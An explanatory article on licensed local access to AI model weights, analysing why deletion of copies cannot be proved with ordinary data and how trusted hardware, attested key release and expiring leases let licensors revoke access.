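# Licensed access to AI model weights and verifiable return or deletion of copies

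## Model weights, licences and what "returned" or "deleted" can mean

Licensed access to model weights means that the developer of an AI model lets a customer run it on the customer's own computers, usually for a fixed term. Most customers of the large AI companies instead send requests over the internet to a model on machines the developer controls, so they never hold a copy. When a licence for a local copy ends, the developer (the licensor) will want some assurance that the customer (the licensee) has kept no working copy. That assurance is hard to give because a model is a computer file, and anyone who can read a file can copy it.

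### What weights are, and what holding them allows

The model behind a chatbot consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers. The program is a sequence of multiplications and additions, and the numbers, called weights, are what it multiplies by. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the results are good. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* describes weights as "the learnable parameters that encode the core intelligence of an AI".

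Running a finished model does not require repeating that training. A computer loads the weights and calculates an answer, so someone with the weights, the program and a big enough machine needs no account with the developer or connection to it. The holder can also change the weights, for instance by fine-tuning, which briefly continues the training on examples the holder chooses and can add or remove behaviour. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on joint guidance in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that organisations holding the weights can alter or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that the provider's own safeguards "are no longer universally enforceable". The guidance concerns models that anyone may download, but the warning depends only on possession of the weights, so it applies equally to a licensee with a readable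 file.

A customer of an online service gets much less access than someone who holds the weights. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on testing whether models leak personal data, compares what an attacker can do in each case. An attacker with the weights can query the model without limit and inspect its internals. A service provider limits how many queries the attacker can make and what the model returns, and may not disclose the model's design. The provider can also end access by closing the account. In an October 2023 post that VentureBeat quoted, OpenAI gave this kind of control as its reason for offering its most capable models only as a service. At that time, it shared the weights of such models only with its partner Microsoft.

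### Why customers want a local copy

Some customers cannot, or do not want to, send their data to anyone else's computers. When Google made its Gemini models available on customers' premises, it said that organisations with the strictest requirements had previously had to "adopt modern AI or protect their data", according to CIO Dive. Google was promoting its own product, but SC Media's *Google brings Gemini AI to on-premises data centers* lists three Singapore government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI among the early adopters.

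Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* describes such a deal for the version that stays connected to the internet. Google supplies and manages the software, while the customer buys, installs and maintains the server. The customer's data stays on its own network. The server must be a Dell machine with eight NVIDIA H200 accelerators (the chips that do the model's arithmetic), in a configuration that Google Cloud certifies, and a Google technician visits to install the software. The model offered in that release is Gemini 2.5 Flash.

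Other customers work on networks with no outside connection. In January 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) announced that the company would deploy one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which does nuclear weapons research for the US government. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reported that by August Venado had moved to a classified network and was running OpenAI's o3 there. OpenAI confirmed the deployment that December in *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025). An April 2026 Vox article, quoted by van der Weij on the forum LessWrong, reported that an OpenAI representative with an armed escort brought the weights to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases. The three announcements do not describe this transfer, and they give no end date or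 terms for getting the weights back.

Governments also have a political reason. They do not want a foreign company to be able to switch off something they depend on. The French developer Mistral AI appeals to this concern in marketing its models. In *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), it argues that every country must control the models it uses and choose where they run. Marchandon (2026) reported in *France’s armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* that the ministry's agreement covers models, software and services, to run on France's own infrastructure. Customers with this motive are difficult licensees because a licensor would like to keep the power to switch the model off remotely.

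"On-premises" does not always mean that the customer receives the model weights. OpenAI describes a partnership with Dell in which Codex, its coding agent, connects to data that companies store on their own premises. Codex could do this without the weights leaving OpenAI.

### One server, one year, and the copies that pile up

A licensor might deliver a 1 TB model (500 billion weights at two bytes each) to a licensee for 12 months, to run on one server with eight accelerators. The server could be the one Google certifies. Its specification gives a fair idea of how many copies would be made in an ordinary year, even without bad intent, if the licensee handled the weights like any other file.

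The file arrives over a network or on a drive, and a drive used for delivery still holds a copy after the installation. The licensee then puts the file on the server's disks. Google's configuration has six 15.36 TB drives for the virtual machines that run the model, enough for about ninety copies. Other drives in the same server are mirrored in pairs, so the server writes the same data to both drives in a pair. If the licensee backs up its servers every night, the first backup copies the file off the server without anyone having decided to copy it.

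To start the model, the server reads the file into main memory (2 TB in Google's configuration, so the whole file fits) and spreads it across the accelerators, about 125 GB on each. These copies disappear when the power goes off, but a crash can leave part of main memory's contents in a diagnostic file on disk.

A licensee may also hold versions of the model that no longer match the original. Engineers often compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 shrinks a 1 TB model to 250 GB, and the result usually works nearly as well. The licensee can also fine-tune the model on its own documents and save the result as another full-sized file or as a small file listing only the changes. These changes can be slight. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026), a proposal for distributing models to many devices, considers minor updates that alter 2–5% of the weights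 and calculates that sending only the differences saves 95–98% of the data. A model updated this way still has at least 95% of its original weights unchanged. A licensor would surely want it to count as a copy, but the licensee's IT department may not think of it as one when asked to delete "the model".

### Encryption, keys and hashes

Encryption uses a key, a secret number typically 32 bytes long, to turn a file into another of about the same size that looks like random noise. A computer with the key can restore the original, but no known method can do so without it in a realistic amount of time. The licensor therefore needs to control 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* proposes a scheme in which only one particular device can unlock the key, so a licensee who copies the encrypted weights to a second machine cannot decrypt them there. However, accelerators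 ordinarily compute with the plaintext (unencrypted) weights. These have to exist somewhere in the licensee's building while the model runs, and the scheme's protection depends heavily on whether the licensee can reach them there.

A hash is a short value, again often 32 bytes, that a computer calculates from a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. So two parties can check that they hold identical copies of a terabyte file by comparing one line of text. At delivery, the licensee can use this to check that the file is the one the licensor sent.

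A hash is much less useful at return. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) suggests comparing hashes to check that a developer has deployed the model it agreed to deploy. The check relies on a trusted company to run the developer's computers and calculate the hash, so it fails if the developer uses its own hardware. A licensor has the same problem because the licensee operates the machine. A more basic limit is that hashes can show that a file is present but cannot show that it is absent. A search for the original's hash will also miss every compressed or fine-tuned version.

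### Five claims about the end of a licence

Month twelve ends, and the licensee reports that the model is "gone". This could mean any of the following.

1. The licence has ended: the licensee no longer has permission to use the model.
2. Access is revoked: the licensee can no longer use a protected copy, whether or not the file still exists.
3. This device is erased: the weights are no longer on one identified machine or disk.
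4. All copies are deleted: the licensee has no usable copy anywhere.
5. The capability is gone: the licensee can no longer do what the model did.

It is tempting to read these as a staircase on which each step brings the next along with it. None of them does.

When a licence ends, the licensee loses permission to use the weights, but the copies on its server remain. OpenAI's *Service terms*, in the version of November 2026, has a section on software and other files that customers install on their own systems. The licence ends automatically when the term expires or on written notice, and a separate clause requires the customer to permanently delete the materials and all copies. The section does not name model weights, but the same division would apply to them. If the licensee holds plaintext weights and nobody deletes them, the server can keep running the model as before.

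Revocation can stop a model from running without removing anything from the server. Google's local Gemini deployment sends a regular signal to Google over the internet. According to Google Cloud, if the signal fails for more than 30 consecutive minutes, the virtual machines holding the model shut down and the customer has no access until contact resumes. The model can then restart, and the documented procedure includes no new installation, which strongly suggests that the encrypted files stay on the disks throughout.

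Suppose instead that the licensor sends an engineer, who watches the licensee overwrite every drive in the server and switch off the power. This device is erased, and the engineer can honestly sign a statement to that effect. The backup from month three is in another building. If it contains plaintext weights, the licensee can buy a second server and carry on. (Erasure does not imply revocation either: a licensee with an encrypted backup and a working key has lost only some hardware.)

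Suppose the licensee deletes every copy of the model, including backups and compressed versions. Over the year it used the model to sort two million customer complaints, and it kept the answers, as it was entitled to. It can use those answers to train a small model that sorts complaints about as well, a technique known as distillation. The licensee then has none of the licensor's files but has lost very little for this one task. The fifth claim is so demanding that a licensor can hardly expect it to hold in full, but it is on the list because it is often what a worried licensor has in mind.

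"Returned" is a looser word than any of these. A borrower who returns a library book no longer has it, but a licensee that sends back a file sends a copy and still has the file. The briefcases at Los Alamos carried weights for installation on Venado, so returning the briefcases would leave the installed copy in place. Returning weights is therefore meaningful only if all copies are deleted or, failing that, access is revoked for every copy that remains. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* counts weights among the releases that nobody can withdraw, even when the developer has shared them only with a known partner.

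Deleting a model is also different from unlearning, which *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* defines as removing an individual's influence from a model after training. A developer may try unlearning when a person asks it to remove their records from the training data. This produces a new set of weights but doesn't change any copies of the old set that the developer has already sent out. A licensee who deletes all its copies doesn't change the developer's own model either, so any influence the records had on that model remains.

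### Three kinds of licensee

How much a licensor can believe depends on who the licensee is and what it can do to the machine.

An honest but careless licensee runs whatever deletion tool the licensor supplies and answers questions truthfully, but it may have forgotten the nightly backup or never known that an engineer had saved a compressed version on a laptop. It can therefore sign a false certificate of deletion in good faith. Good record-keeping helps a lot in this case, and so does encryption, because a forgotten copy that nobody can decrypt does no harm.

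A dishonest licensee with software control has the administrator's password and intends to keep the model. It can copy any file the server can read and alter the operating system so that a full disk looks empty to the licensor's checking program, but it cannot open the server's case. A company that rents a server in someone else's guarded data centre is roughly in this position. Against such a licensee, the licensor needs a part of the machine that the administrator's password does not control. Processor makers sell one, called a trusted execution environment, which is designed to hide its contents from the machine's operator.

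A dishonest licensee with physical control can do all this and can also take the server apart, remove drives, and attach instruments to the wiring between the processor and its memory. If it keeps the hardware, it can go on trying for years after the licence ends. Few licensees would attempt this, and fewer have the laboratory for it. But the server in the running example is in the licensee's building, and under terms like Google's the licensee buys and maintains it, so a licensor grants physical control by default when it agrees to a local copy.

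## Why no exchange of ordinary data can prove that no copy remains

A licensee can mean five things by "gone", and a licensor usually wants the one in which no usable copy survives anywhere. If the weights are an ordinary file, the licensee cannot prove this by sending anything, whether a document, a recording or a test result. Cryptographers treat this as almost self-evident. *Secure Software Leasing Without Assumptions* (Broadbent, Jeffery and colleagues, 2021) studies software that a user can run for a time and then provably give back. The paper describes this as "unachievable using classical information alone", since nobody can stop a user from keeping a copy. Classical information means everything that today's computers store and send, as opposed to quantum states.

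The reasoning behind that sentence needs a fuller explanation, because each technique that gives a licensor some assurance works by making one step in the reasoning false.

### The four premises

1. To use the weights, the licensee must at some time be able to read them.
2. Anyone who can read ordinary data can copy it without changing the original.
3. The licensee can keep the copy where the licensor cannot look.
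4. A licensee with a hidden copy can behave exactly like a licensee without one.

Encryption alone does not get around premise 1. Tygar and Yee, in their account of secure hardware built at Carnegie Mellon University, explain that selling a program in encrypted form does not protect it, because the user's machine has to hold the decrypted program in memory to run it. A user can steal a program marked "execute only" by reading the memory while it runs. Similarly, the administrator of an ordinary server can access the plaintext weights on its accelerators.

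Premise 2 distinguishes files from most other things people lend. *Proving Erasure* (Coiteux-Roy and Wolf, 2019) begins with a story about sailors who tied their bags with a "thief knot", which looks almost the same as the common reef knot. A thief who opened a bag would retie it with a reef knot, and the owner would know it had been opened. Reading a file leaves no such sign in the file itself. An operating system may record that someone read the file, but that record is also data on the licensee's machine, and the administrator can edit it.

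A copy is easy to hide. One drive from the server in the running example holds fifteen copies of the model and fits in a coat pocket. To find a hidden copy, the licensor would have to search every building, home and cloud account the licensee's staff can reach. The search might fail even if the licensor found the right drive, because the licensee can encrypt the copy with its own key, which makes the drive look like any other encrypted drive.

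As for premise 4, a drive on a shelf does not slow the server down or change any answer it gives.

### The derivation

Suppose the licensor can design any check it likes but can learn about the licensee only from the data the licensee sends. The check can last a minute or a year, include surprise questions, and use as much computing power as the licensor can buy.

An honest licensee follows a procedure H, which is to answer the questions, delete the file when told to, and report the result. Honest licensees sometimes fail the check because of faults such as a broken disk, so we assume that it accepts H with probability 1 − e, where e is a small false-alarm rate.

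Now take a cheater, C. Before the check begins, C copies the file to a spare drive, unplugs the drive and puts it on a shelf. C then runs H, exactly as written, on the original file. Every message the licensor receives comes from the same procedure working on the same data, so the licensor's view (the full record of messages) has the same probability distribution in both cases:

view with C = view with H

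The licensor's decision can depend only on that view and on its own random choices. Therefore

Pr[accept C] = Pr[accept H] = 1 − e

and C still has the model.

If d is the probability that the check wrongly accepts such a cheater, then e + d = 1. A licensor who ignored the licensee and tossed a coin would have e = d = ½, which also adds up to 1, so even the most elaborate check separates this cheater from an honest licensee no better than a coin does. A check that wrongly fails 1% of honest licensees passes 99% of these cheaters, and one that catches 90% of these cheaters also fails 90% of honest licensees. A licensor who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the licensee is a C rather than an H should still think 5% after a pass.

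Better cryptography does not change this. Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila (2012), in *Quantum one-time programs*, consider the closely related problem of making a program that works only once. Software alone cannot do this because the user can copy the program before running it. They add that assuming some mathematical problem is too hard to solve does not help, and that the sender needs something more, such as secure hardware or interaction. Interaction helps because a sender who takes part in every run can keep something back. Questions at the end of a licence come too late for that, because the licensee has already had a year to read the whole file.

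C does not have to be dishonest. The licensor's view is also the same when a licensee runs H in good faith but has forgotten a plaintext backup.

### Evidence a licensee might offer

Some kinds of evidence look as though they ought to escape the argument. They don't, but most of them do establish something.

The simplest approach is to send the file back. Hackers did this with stolen data in May 2026. Riess and Maruf (2026), in *Data stolen in Canvas hack that hit thousands of schools*, report that Instructure, the company behind the online learning platform Canvas, announced that the hackers had returned the data and supplied "shred logs" as confirmation that they had destroyed it. According to Help Net Security's *Instructure took a risky approach to recover stolen Canvas data* (2026), the hackers claimed to have taken 3.65 TB, over three times the size of the model in the running example.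 Instructure conceded that there is "never complete certainty" in dealings with criminals. Help Net Security points out that the victim has only the attackers' word that they did not copy or share the data.

Unlike an extortionist, a licensee has a business to lose, but the returned file would look the same from either. It shows that the sender had an intact copy when it sent the file. The file is useful if the licensor wants to see how the licensee has fine-tuned the model, but it is, if anything, evidence against deletion.

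A hash of the file is even weaker evidence. The licensee could have calculated the 32-byte hash on the day of delivery and kept it, so a correct hash does not even show that the licensee has the file now. The licensor can fix this by sending a fresh random number and asking for the hash of the number and the file together. A correct answer then shows that the licensee can still access the file, but the licensor wants evidence that it can't.

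A licensee cannot prove that it overwrote a disk with zeros by sending a hash of the disk, because anyone can calculate the hash of that many zeros without wiping anything. Random data chosen by the licensor is harder to fake, but *Deleting Secret Data with Public Verifiability*, by Hao, Clarke and Zorzo, describes the flaw in one such scheme. The disk is meant to overwrite itself with the random patterns and then send them back, but it can send them back without overwriting anything. The test works only if the device has no room for both the patterns and the old data.

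A signed log does not prove deletion. A digital signature shows which key signed a text and that nobody has altered the text since, but the text can still be false. Hao and colleagues observe that existing deletion programs all give a "one-bit return", meaning that the user sends a command to delete and gets back either success or failure. When a Windows user deletes a file, the system reports success after removing only the link to it, and the contents stay on the disk. A signature on that report would identify the signer without showing whether the contents were erased. Tygar and Yee also point out that on an ordinary computer, nothing prevents an attacker from changing the logs.

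A log signed by the chip would be better evidence. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes chips that occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in their memory, or a hash of them, ideally with the chip's own signature. It estimates that this is one to five years away. The records are meant for checking how someone trained a model, but a licensor could also use them to learn which chips had held its weights and when. If the chip protects its signing key, the licensee cannot forge an entry. An entry from the end of the licence showing other contents would be good evidence of what that chip's memory held at that moment, but not of what is stored on a separate drive that has no such chip.

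The more interesting use of a signature is to establish liability later. Hao and colleagues built a system in which a security chip encrypts the data, keeps the key, and on request signs a statement that it has deleted the key. If the key ever turns up, anyone can use the signature to prove that the vendor is liable. They acknowledge that this replaces the original problem with an easier one, since the system lets anyone verify that a deletion failed but still can't show that one succeeded.

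A video of a wipe shows at best that somebody wiped the drive in front of the camera, not that no other copy exists. Hackers broke into PowerSchool, an American education technology company, in December 2024 and took data on more than 60 million students and nine million teachers. The company paid a ransom and received a video that purported to show the data being deleted. Smalley reports in *Despite ransom payment, PowerSchool hacker now extorting individual school districts* that someone later tried to extort school districts with samples that matched the December data. A source familiar with the investigation said that four school boards had received demands. If an engineer sent by the licensor held the camera and chose the drives, the licensor could trust the recording, but it would still show only those drives.

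### Deleting or splitting the key

Encrypting the weights and deleting only the key is better than any of these, because it makes all the encrypted backups unreadable at once, including those nobody can reach. But a key is ordinary data too, and a licensee who can read it can write it on a slip of paper, which is easier to hide than a drive. Hao and colleagues warn that storing the key on the same disk as the encrypted data can even make things worse, since an attacker with forensic tools then has to recover only a few bytes to decrypt everything. A licensee who could read the key could also have decrypted the weights and saved them in plaintext, and deleting the key later does not affect that copy.

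So deleting the key proves something only if the licensee never had it in readable form. This requires hardware that held the key and used it on the licensee's behalf, so the assurance is only as reliable as that hardware.

Secret sharing divides a key among several parties so that no single party can betray the licensor. It splits the key into, say, five shares, so that any three can rebuild it but any two reveal nothing. A system called Vanish scattered the shares across a large public network of computers whose membership was always changing, so that the shares would disappear by themselves as machines left. Hao and colleagues recount that it failed when other researchers crawled the network continuously and collected the shares before they vanished. Each share was a small piece of ordinary data, as easy to copy as the key it came from.

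Choosing the holders of the key shares more carefully (for instance, the licensor, an auditor and a bank) would stop that attack. It would also prevent the licensee from decrypting the weights before enough holders agreed, which is useful at the start of a licence. But the shares have to be combined on some machine to run the model. If the licensee can read that machine, the licensee has the whole key from the first day, and having split it does not help when the licence ends.

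### Does the argument prove too much?

People routinely verify that things have been destroyed. An inspector who watches a crew crush forty numbered machines can reasonably conclude that those machines no longer exist. The argument would therefore be flawed if it implied that nobody can ever verify destruction.

It doesn't show that, because premise 2 is false of machines. *Quantum encryption with certified deletion* (Broadbent and Islam, 2019) compares a ciphertext (an encrypted file) with a locked safe. Someone who borrows the safe without the key and returns it in its original state can no longer read what is inside, and the return proves this. With a digital ciphertext, the borrower can keep a copy, which works just as well as the original once the key is revealed. Premise 3 is a problem for physical inspection too, since an undeclared forty-first machine would also fool the inspector.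 But making that machine takes parts and a workshop and probably leaves invoices, while copying the model takes only about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second.

The comparison with a safe holds only if the borrower never had the safe and the key at the same time. A licensee who has run the model for a year has, in effect, had both and could have copied the weights. Even if the weights had been delivered in a physical safe, the licensor would not know what the licensee had kept.

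Counting does work for the physical parts of the arrangement. A licensor can list the serial numbers of the drives in the server, then remove and shred those drives when the license ends. This ensures that no copy remains on them, but other drives could still hold one.

A more practical objection is that nobody needs certainty. This is correct and consistent with the derivation. The equation e + d = 1 holds for a licensee who makes a hidden copy and then follows the procedure exactly, but many leftover copies arise in other ways. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 licences end in the same month. Eighty licensees have no copy left, fifteen have one they have forgotten, and five have deliberately hidden one. If a careful inventory and a good deletion tool remove twelve of the forgotten copies, the share of licensees with a copy falls from 20% to 8%. That reduction is well worth paying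 for, but all five hidden copies remain, and these probably worry the licensor most.

Existing guidance on erasure already aims for this kind of partial result. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), written for the US standards agency NIST, defines sanitization as making access to the data on a storage medium infeasible "for a given level of effort". The definition therefore covers only a single medium and an attacker with limited resources.

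The hard part for an honest licensee is knowing what to delete. Garg, Goldwasser and Vasudevan (2020), in *Formalizing Data Deletion in the Context of the Right to be Forgotten*, accept that proving deletion is impossible in general because a malicious party can always make secret copies. They instead define what a party that sincerely wants to delete should aim for. They compare two worlds, one in which the party received the data and later deleted it, and one in which the data never arrived. Deletion is complete if the party's memory, and whatever it has sent to outsiders, look the same (or very nearly) in both.

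For the 1 TB model, this test covers the compressed version on an engineer's laptop and the diagnostic file from a crash, which an instruction to "delete the model" might not. It also shows why a licensee has to track where its copies go from day one, since it cannot otherwise find them in month twelve. Taken literally, the test is too strict for a licence, because the licensee would also have to delete the two million sorted complaints it paid for. A contract could use the same idea and list the exceptions.

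### What each technique gives up

A licensor who wants stronger assurance than this against a dishonest licensee has to make one of the premises false. Garg and colleagues name two exceptions to their impossibility remark, limits on the other party's storage and the use of quantum data. Tygar and Yee propose an older approach, protected hardware, in which a shielded processor computes with secrets that the processor's owner cannot read.

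Premise 1 also fails if the licensor withholds part of the model and performs that part of the calculation on request. An online service is the extreme case, since it withholds the whole model. *Quantum One-Time Protection of any Randomized Algorithm* (2024) describes the software owner's choice. Users can make unlimited copies of a program they receive, even if it has been deliberately scrambled, but if the owner keeps the program, users have to communicate with the owner's server. A laboratory on a classified network, like the one that runs OpenAI's model at Los Alamos, can hardly accept having to communicate with a licensor's server.

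Premise 2 does not hold for quantum techniques, because nobody can in general copy an unknown quantum state. But these techniques have the same weakness as the safe in the comparison. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) proves that a holder who has already decrypted a quantum ciphertext can still produce a valid certificate of deletion. Decryption that almost always succeeds barely disturbs the quantum state, so the holder can read the message, write it down, and then delete the ciphertext in the approved way. This seriously limits the use of quantum techniques for a model that the licensee has to decrypt into ordinary numbers before running it.

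Overwriting a device and limiting what can leave it both aim to deny the licensee a place to hide a copy. *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors* (2022) describes proofs of erasure as a limited form of deletion that depends on the device having bounded memory. Overwriting could equally be grouped under premise 4, because a device that kept the old data would lack room for the new data it needs to answer as an honest device would. Tracing changes none of the four premises. It accepts that the licensee can keep a copy and tries to make doing so not worth the risk. Its drawback, which Coiteux-Roy and Wolf note for watermarks, is that it identifies the source of a leak only once the leaked data surfaces.

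| Technique | Premise it denies | What the licensor relies on instead |
|---|---|---|
| Protected hardware | 1: the licensee can read the weights | The licensee cannot get inside the hardware |
| Withheld parts | 1: the licensee can read the weights | The licensee cannot rebuild the missing part, and stays connected |
| Quantum states | 2: reading allows copying | Both sides have quantum equipment, and the licensee has not already extracted the weights as ordinary data |
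| Overwriting | 3: the licensee can hide a copy | The device has no spare memory, and the weights never left it |
| Limits on outgoing data | 3: the licensee can hide a copy | The licensor knows and controls every route out of the server |
| Tracing | None | A kept copy will surface, and the penalty is large enough to deter |

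## Encrypted weights and keys that expire

Protected hardware aims to let a licensee run a model without being able to read its weights. The licensee stores the encrypted model, runs it and gets the answers, but the decrypted weights exist only in a part of the machine that the licensee's own administrators cannot open. Extra copies of the encrypted file therefore hardly matter. The licensor ends the licence by withholding a 32-byte key, and the licensee does not have to delete the terabyte of encrypted weights on its disks.

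Several companies now sell this to model developers. NVIDIA publishes a design for running proprietary models on customers' own servers. NVIDIA argues that the design protects both the developer's model and the customer's data, whereas an online service mainly protects the model and an open-weight model mainly protects the data. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* names Dell, SpaceXAI and the voice AI company Deepgram among the users.

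The Weight Custody Manifest (WCM) covers the licensor's side of the problem in more detail. OPAQUE released this open specification in September 2026, and it is still in preview. The company sells software for protected hardware, so it benefits if the idea succeeds. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* quotes Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, as saying that existing systems protect the customer from the model, while "WCM protects the model from the customer".

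### The protected environment

A trusted execution environment (TEE) shuts out even the machine's operating system. On servers it is usually a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs inside the real one. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*, a company's account of its own product, explains that the processor isolates the small memory stores inside the chip and encrypts main memory with a temporary key, so an administrator who copies the server's memory can't read it.

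The accelerators need the same protection, because they hold the weights while the model runs. According to NVIDIA, its HGX B200 and B300 systems can protect up to eight accelerators working together, just enough for the running example, and encrypt the traffic between them. Each accelerator also contains a private signing key, fused into the chip at the factory, that no software can read. Attestation depends on this key because its signature shows that a statement came from a genuine chip.

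### From an encrypted file to a running model

WCM and NVIDIA's design follow much the same sequence. For the 1 TB model it would go like this.

1. The licensor encrypts the weights with a key made for this licensee and delivers the file. The licensee can store it and back it up like any other file.
2. The licensor builds the serving program (the software that loads the weights and answers requests) and records its measurement, a hash of the software as it should look when it starts. A signed file called the manifest identifies the weights and lists the measurements that the licensor accepts.
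3. The licensee starts the serving program in a TEE covering the processor and the accelerators. The program asks the key broker for the key, and the broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once.
4. The environment creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can use the public key to encrypt a message, but only the private key, which stays inside the environment, can decrypt it. The hardware signs evidence that ties together the challenge, the measurement and the public key.
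5. The broker checks that the signatures lead back to the chip makers' certificates, that nobody has revoked those certificates, that the measurement is on the list, and that the challenge is the one it has just sent.
6. The broker encrypts the model's key with the temporary public key and sends it. The environment unlocks the key, decrypts the weights into protected memory and starts serving.

The challenge prevents the licensee from recording the evidence of one honest launch and sending it again later. The temporary key protects against a licensee who runs the approved program on one machine and sends its evidence to the broker from another. The broker would accept the evidence, but the second machine could not decrypt the key it received.

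A licensee could also write and sign its own manifest approving a program that saves the weights to disk, and the signatures would be valid. In the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, Siddique explains that the broker must therefore know in advance which manifest to trust, instead of accepting whichever one comes with the request.

In WCM, the model's builder and a custodian both sign the manifest, and the custodian runs the broker. The licensor could fill both roles or appoint a third party as custodian. Appointing the licensee would be a mistake unless the broker is itself protected. Confidential AI protects its broker by running it inside a TEE.

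### What the measurement leaves out

A measurement taken at launch covers only the software present at launch. Confidential AI had this problem because its system protects a whole server, on which many separately packaged programs start and stop. Two different programs on the same server produce the same attestation, so if the broker had relied on the launch measurement alone, any program on an approved server could have fetched a key meant for another. The company's fix adds the identity of the individual program to the evidence. The broker then refuses the key to a different program, and also to the same program started with different options, which might, for instance, turn on detailed debugging output.

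The broker also needs correct values to compare the evidence with. IETF's *CoRIM* (2026), a draft internet standard for describing them, says they may come from manufacturers, distributors or device owners. A licensor should be wary of values from device owners. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the software supplier and the "platform operator" register the values for the protected system, and in the running example the operator would presumably be the licensee. The licensor therefore has to check the values itself, or the licensee could register an altered system as the approved one.

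Each security patch changes the software's measurement, so the broker will refuse the patched version until the licensor approves it. The licensor must then remove the old version from the approved list. Otherwise, a licensee who reads about the flaw that was fixed can restart the old version and use the flaw to get at the weights.

### Leases

NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup. If the broker refuses to release the key in month twelve, that alone will not stop a model that is already running, so the licensee can keep using it by leaving the server on.

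WCM closes this gap by making each authorization expire after a short, set period. The environment must get a new one from the broker before then, or stop serving and wipe its key.

Suppose a lease lasts 24 hours and the licensor revokes access at noon on Tuesday. The environment's last successful renewal was at noon or earlier, so its lease expires by noon on Wednesday. More generally, if a lease lasts T hours and the environment renews it every r hours, the last renewal happened at most r hours before the revocation, so service ends between T − r and T hours after the revocation.

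The same calculation applies if the broker breaks down. If an outage begins just before a renewal is due, the environment has T − r hours of lease left, so that is the longest outage it is certain to survive.

| Lease | Renewal | Service ends after revocation | Outage it is certain to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | every 24 hours | 0–24 hours | none |
| 24 hours | every 6 hours | 18–24 hours | 18 hours |
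| 30 minutes | every 5 minutes | 25–30 minutes | 25 minutes |

Any tolerance for outages delays revocation by the same amount of time. The right setting depends on the customer. A hospital would surely object to losing its model because a broker in another country had been down for half an hour. Fortanix (2026), which sells key-release software, offers to run the broker on several machines so that one failure does not stop it. That helps, but a network fault between the licensee and the broker has the same effect as an outage.

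A restart during a broker outage is worse, because the key is held only in the environment's memory and is lost when the environment shuts down. After even a routine reboot, a server cannot run the model again until the broker is back, regardless of whether its lease had 20 hours left.

The delay matters mainly when the licensor wants to end a licence early. When a licence expires on schedule, the broker knows the date from the start and can shorten the last lease to end then.

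### Clocks and isolated networks

These figures assume that the environment has the correct time. Siddique says that whoever deploys WCM has to connect it to a suitable time source. The obvious source is the server's own clock, but the licensee's administrator can set that clock. If the program relies on it, the administrator can keep turning it back so that the lease never expires.

The program needs either a timer that the administrator cannot change or a signed time from the broker. The broker must sign the time in response to a fresh challenge from the environment, or the licensee could record Monday's message and replay it on Thursday. A lease could also expire after a certain number of requests, which the program can count without a clock. The licensee could not reset the count by restarting the program, which would then have to request the key from the broker again.

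Pausing the environment is harder to deal with. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* accepts that the operator of a server can stop a protected program or refuse to run it. A licensee who stops the model permanently hurts only itself. But if the licensee pauses the environment an hour after revocation, and the environment's timer pauses too, the licensee can resume the model six months later with most of a one-day lease left. The lease would still limit how long the model ran after revocation, but not when it ran.

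On an isolated network, such as the one at Los Alamos, the environment cannot reach an outside broker. A broker inside the site can release keys and renew leases, and Fortanix advertises its system for sites like these. However, news that the licensor has revoked access reaches that broker only when someone brings it in, and the licensee decides who comes in. So the broker's own authority has to expire as well. If a courier brings it a signed permission every 30 days and it never grants a lease beyond that permission, service ends at most 30 days after the licensor stops sending the courier. Information about the hardware is also delayed. If a chip maker withdraws a certificate because someone has broken that type of chip, an isolated broker continues to accept the chip until the next delivery.

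A device-bound licence, like the one in *Separating Intelligence from Inference*, needs no renewal. The device contacts the licensor once to register. The licensor's server checks the device's attestation and sends back the key, locked to that device's TEE. This would suit an isolated site, but without renewal the scheme limits only where the licensee can use the model, not for how long. A licensor could add an expiry date, but that would bring back the problem of the clock.

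The proposal also accepts a very broad range of hardware as TEEs, including the TPM, a small security chip found in most business computers. A TPM can guard a key, but it does not shield the main memory or the accelerators. On a machine with no stronger protection, the administrator could wait for the program to decrypt the weights and then copy them.

### What OPAQUE has tested

OPAQUE published 91 conformance tests with the specification, divided into four levels of 32, 37, 12 and 10 tests. They cover manifest signatures, the decision to release a key, the handling of the key while the model runs, and the lineage of derived models. The reference software passes all of them.

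These tests check whether a broker correctly decides to release or refuse a key. In Siddique's own demonstration, the broker released the key for a request with the approved measurement, then refused a request with the measurement of a modified program, giving the reason "measurement not in accepted_measurements". Both requests used made-up evidence, the key was a placeholder, and, as Help Net Security points out, the broker and the serving program ran together in one ordinary process. The 91 tests use invented certificates for the processors and skip all cryptographic checks on accelerators.

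Passing the test is still useful, because the hardware would be pointless if the broker accepted the wrong measurement. But a pass shows only that the code follows the rules, and Siddique calls the result a self-test rather than an independent certification.

OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on real hardware, with an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and with AMD and Intel servers at Microsoft's and Google's cloud services. This is better evidence because it shows that real chips produce attestations the broker can use. But it falls short of testing eight accelerators that share a terabyte of weights in the building of a customer who might want to keep them.

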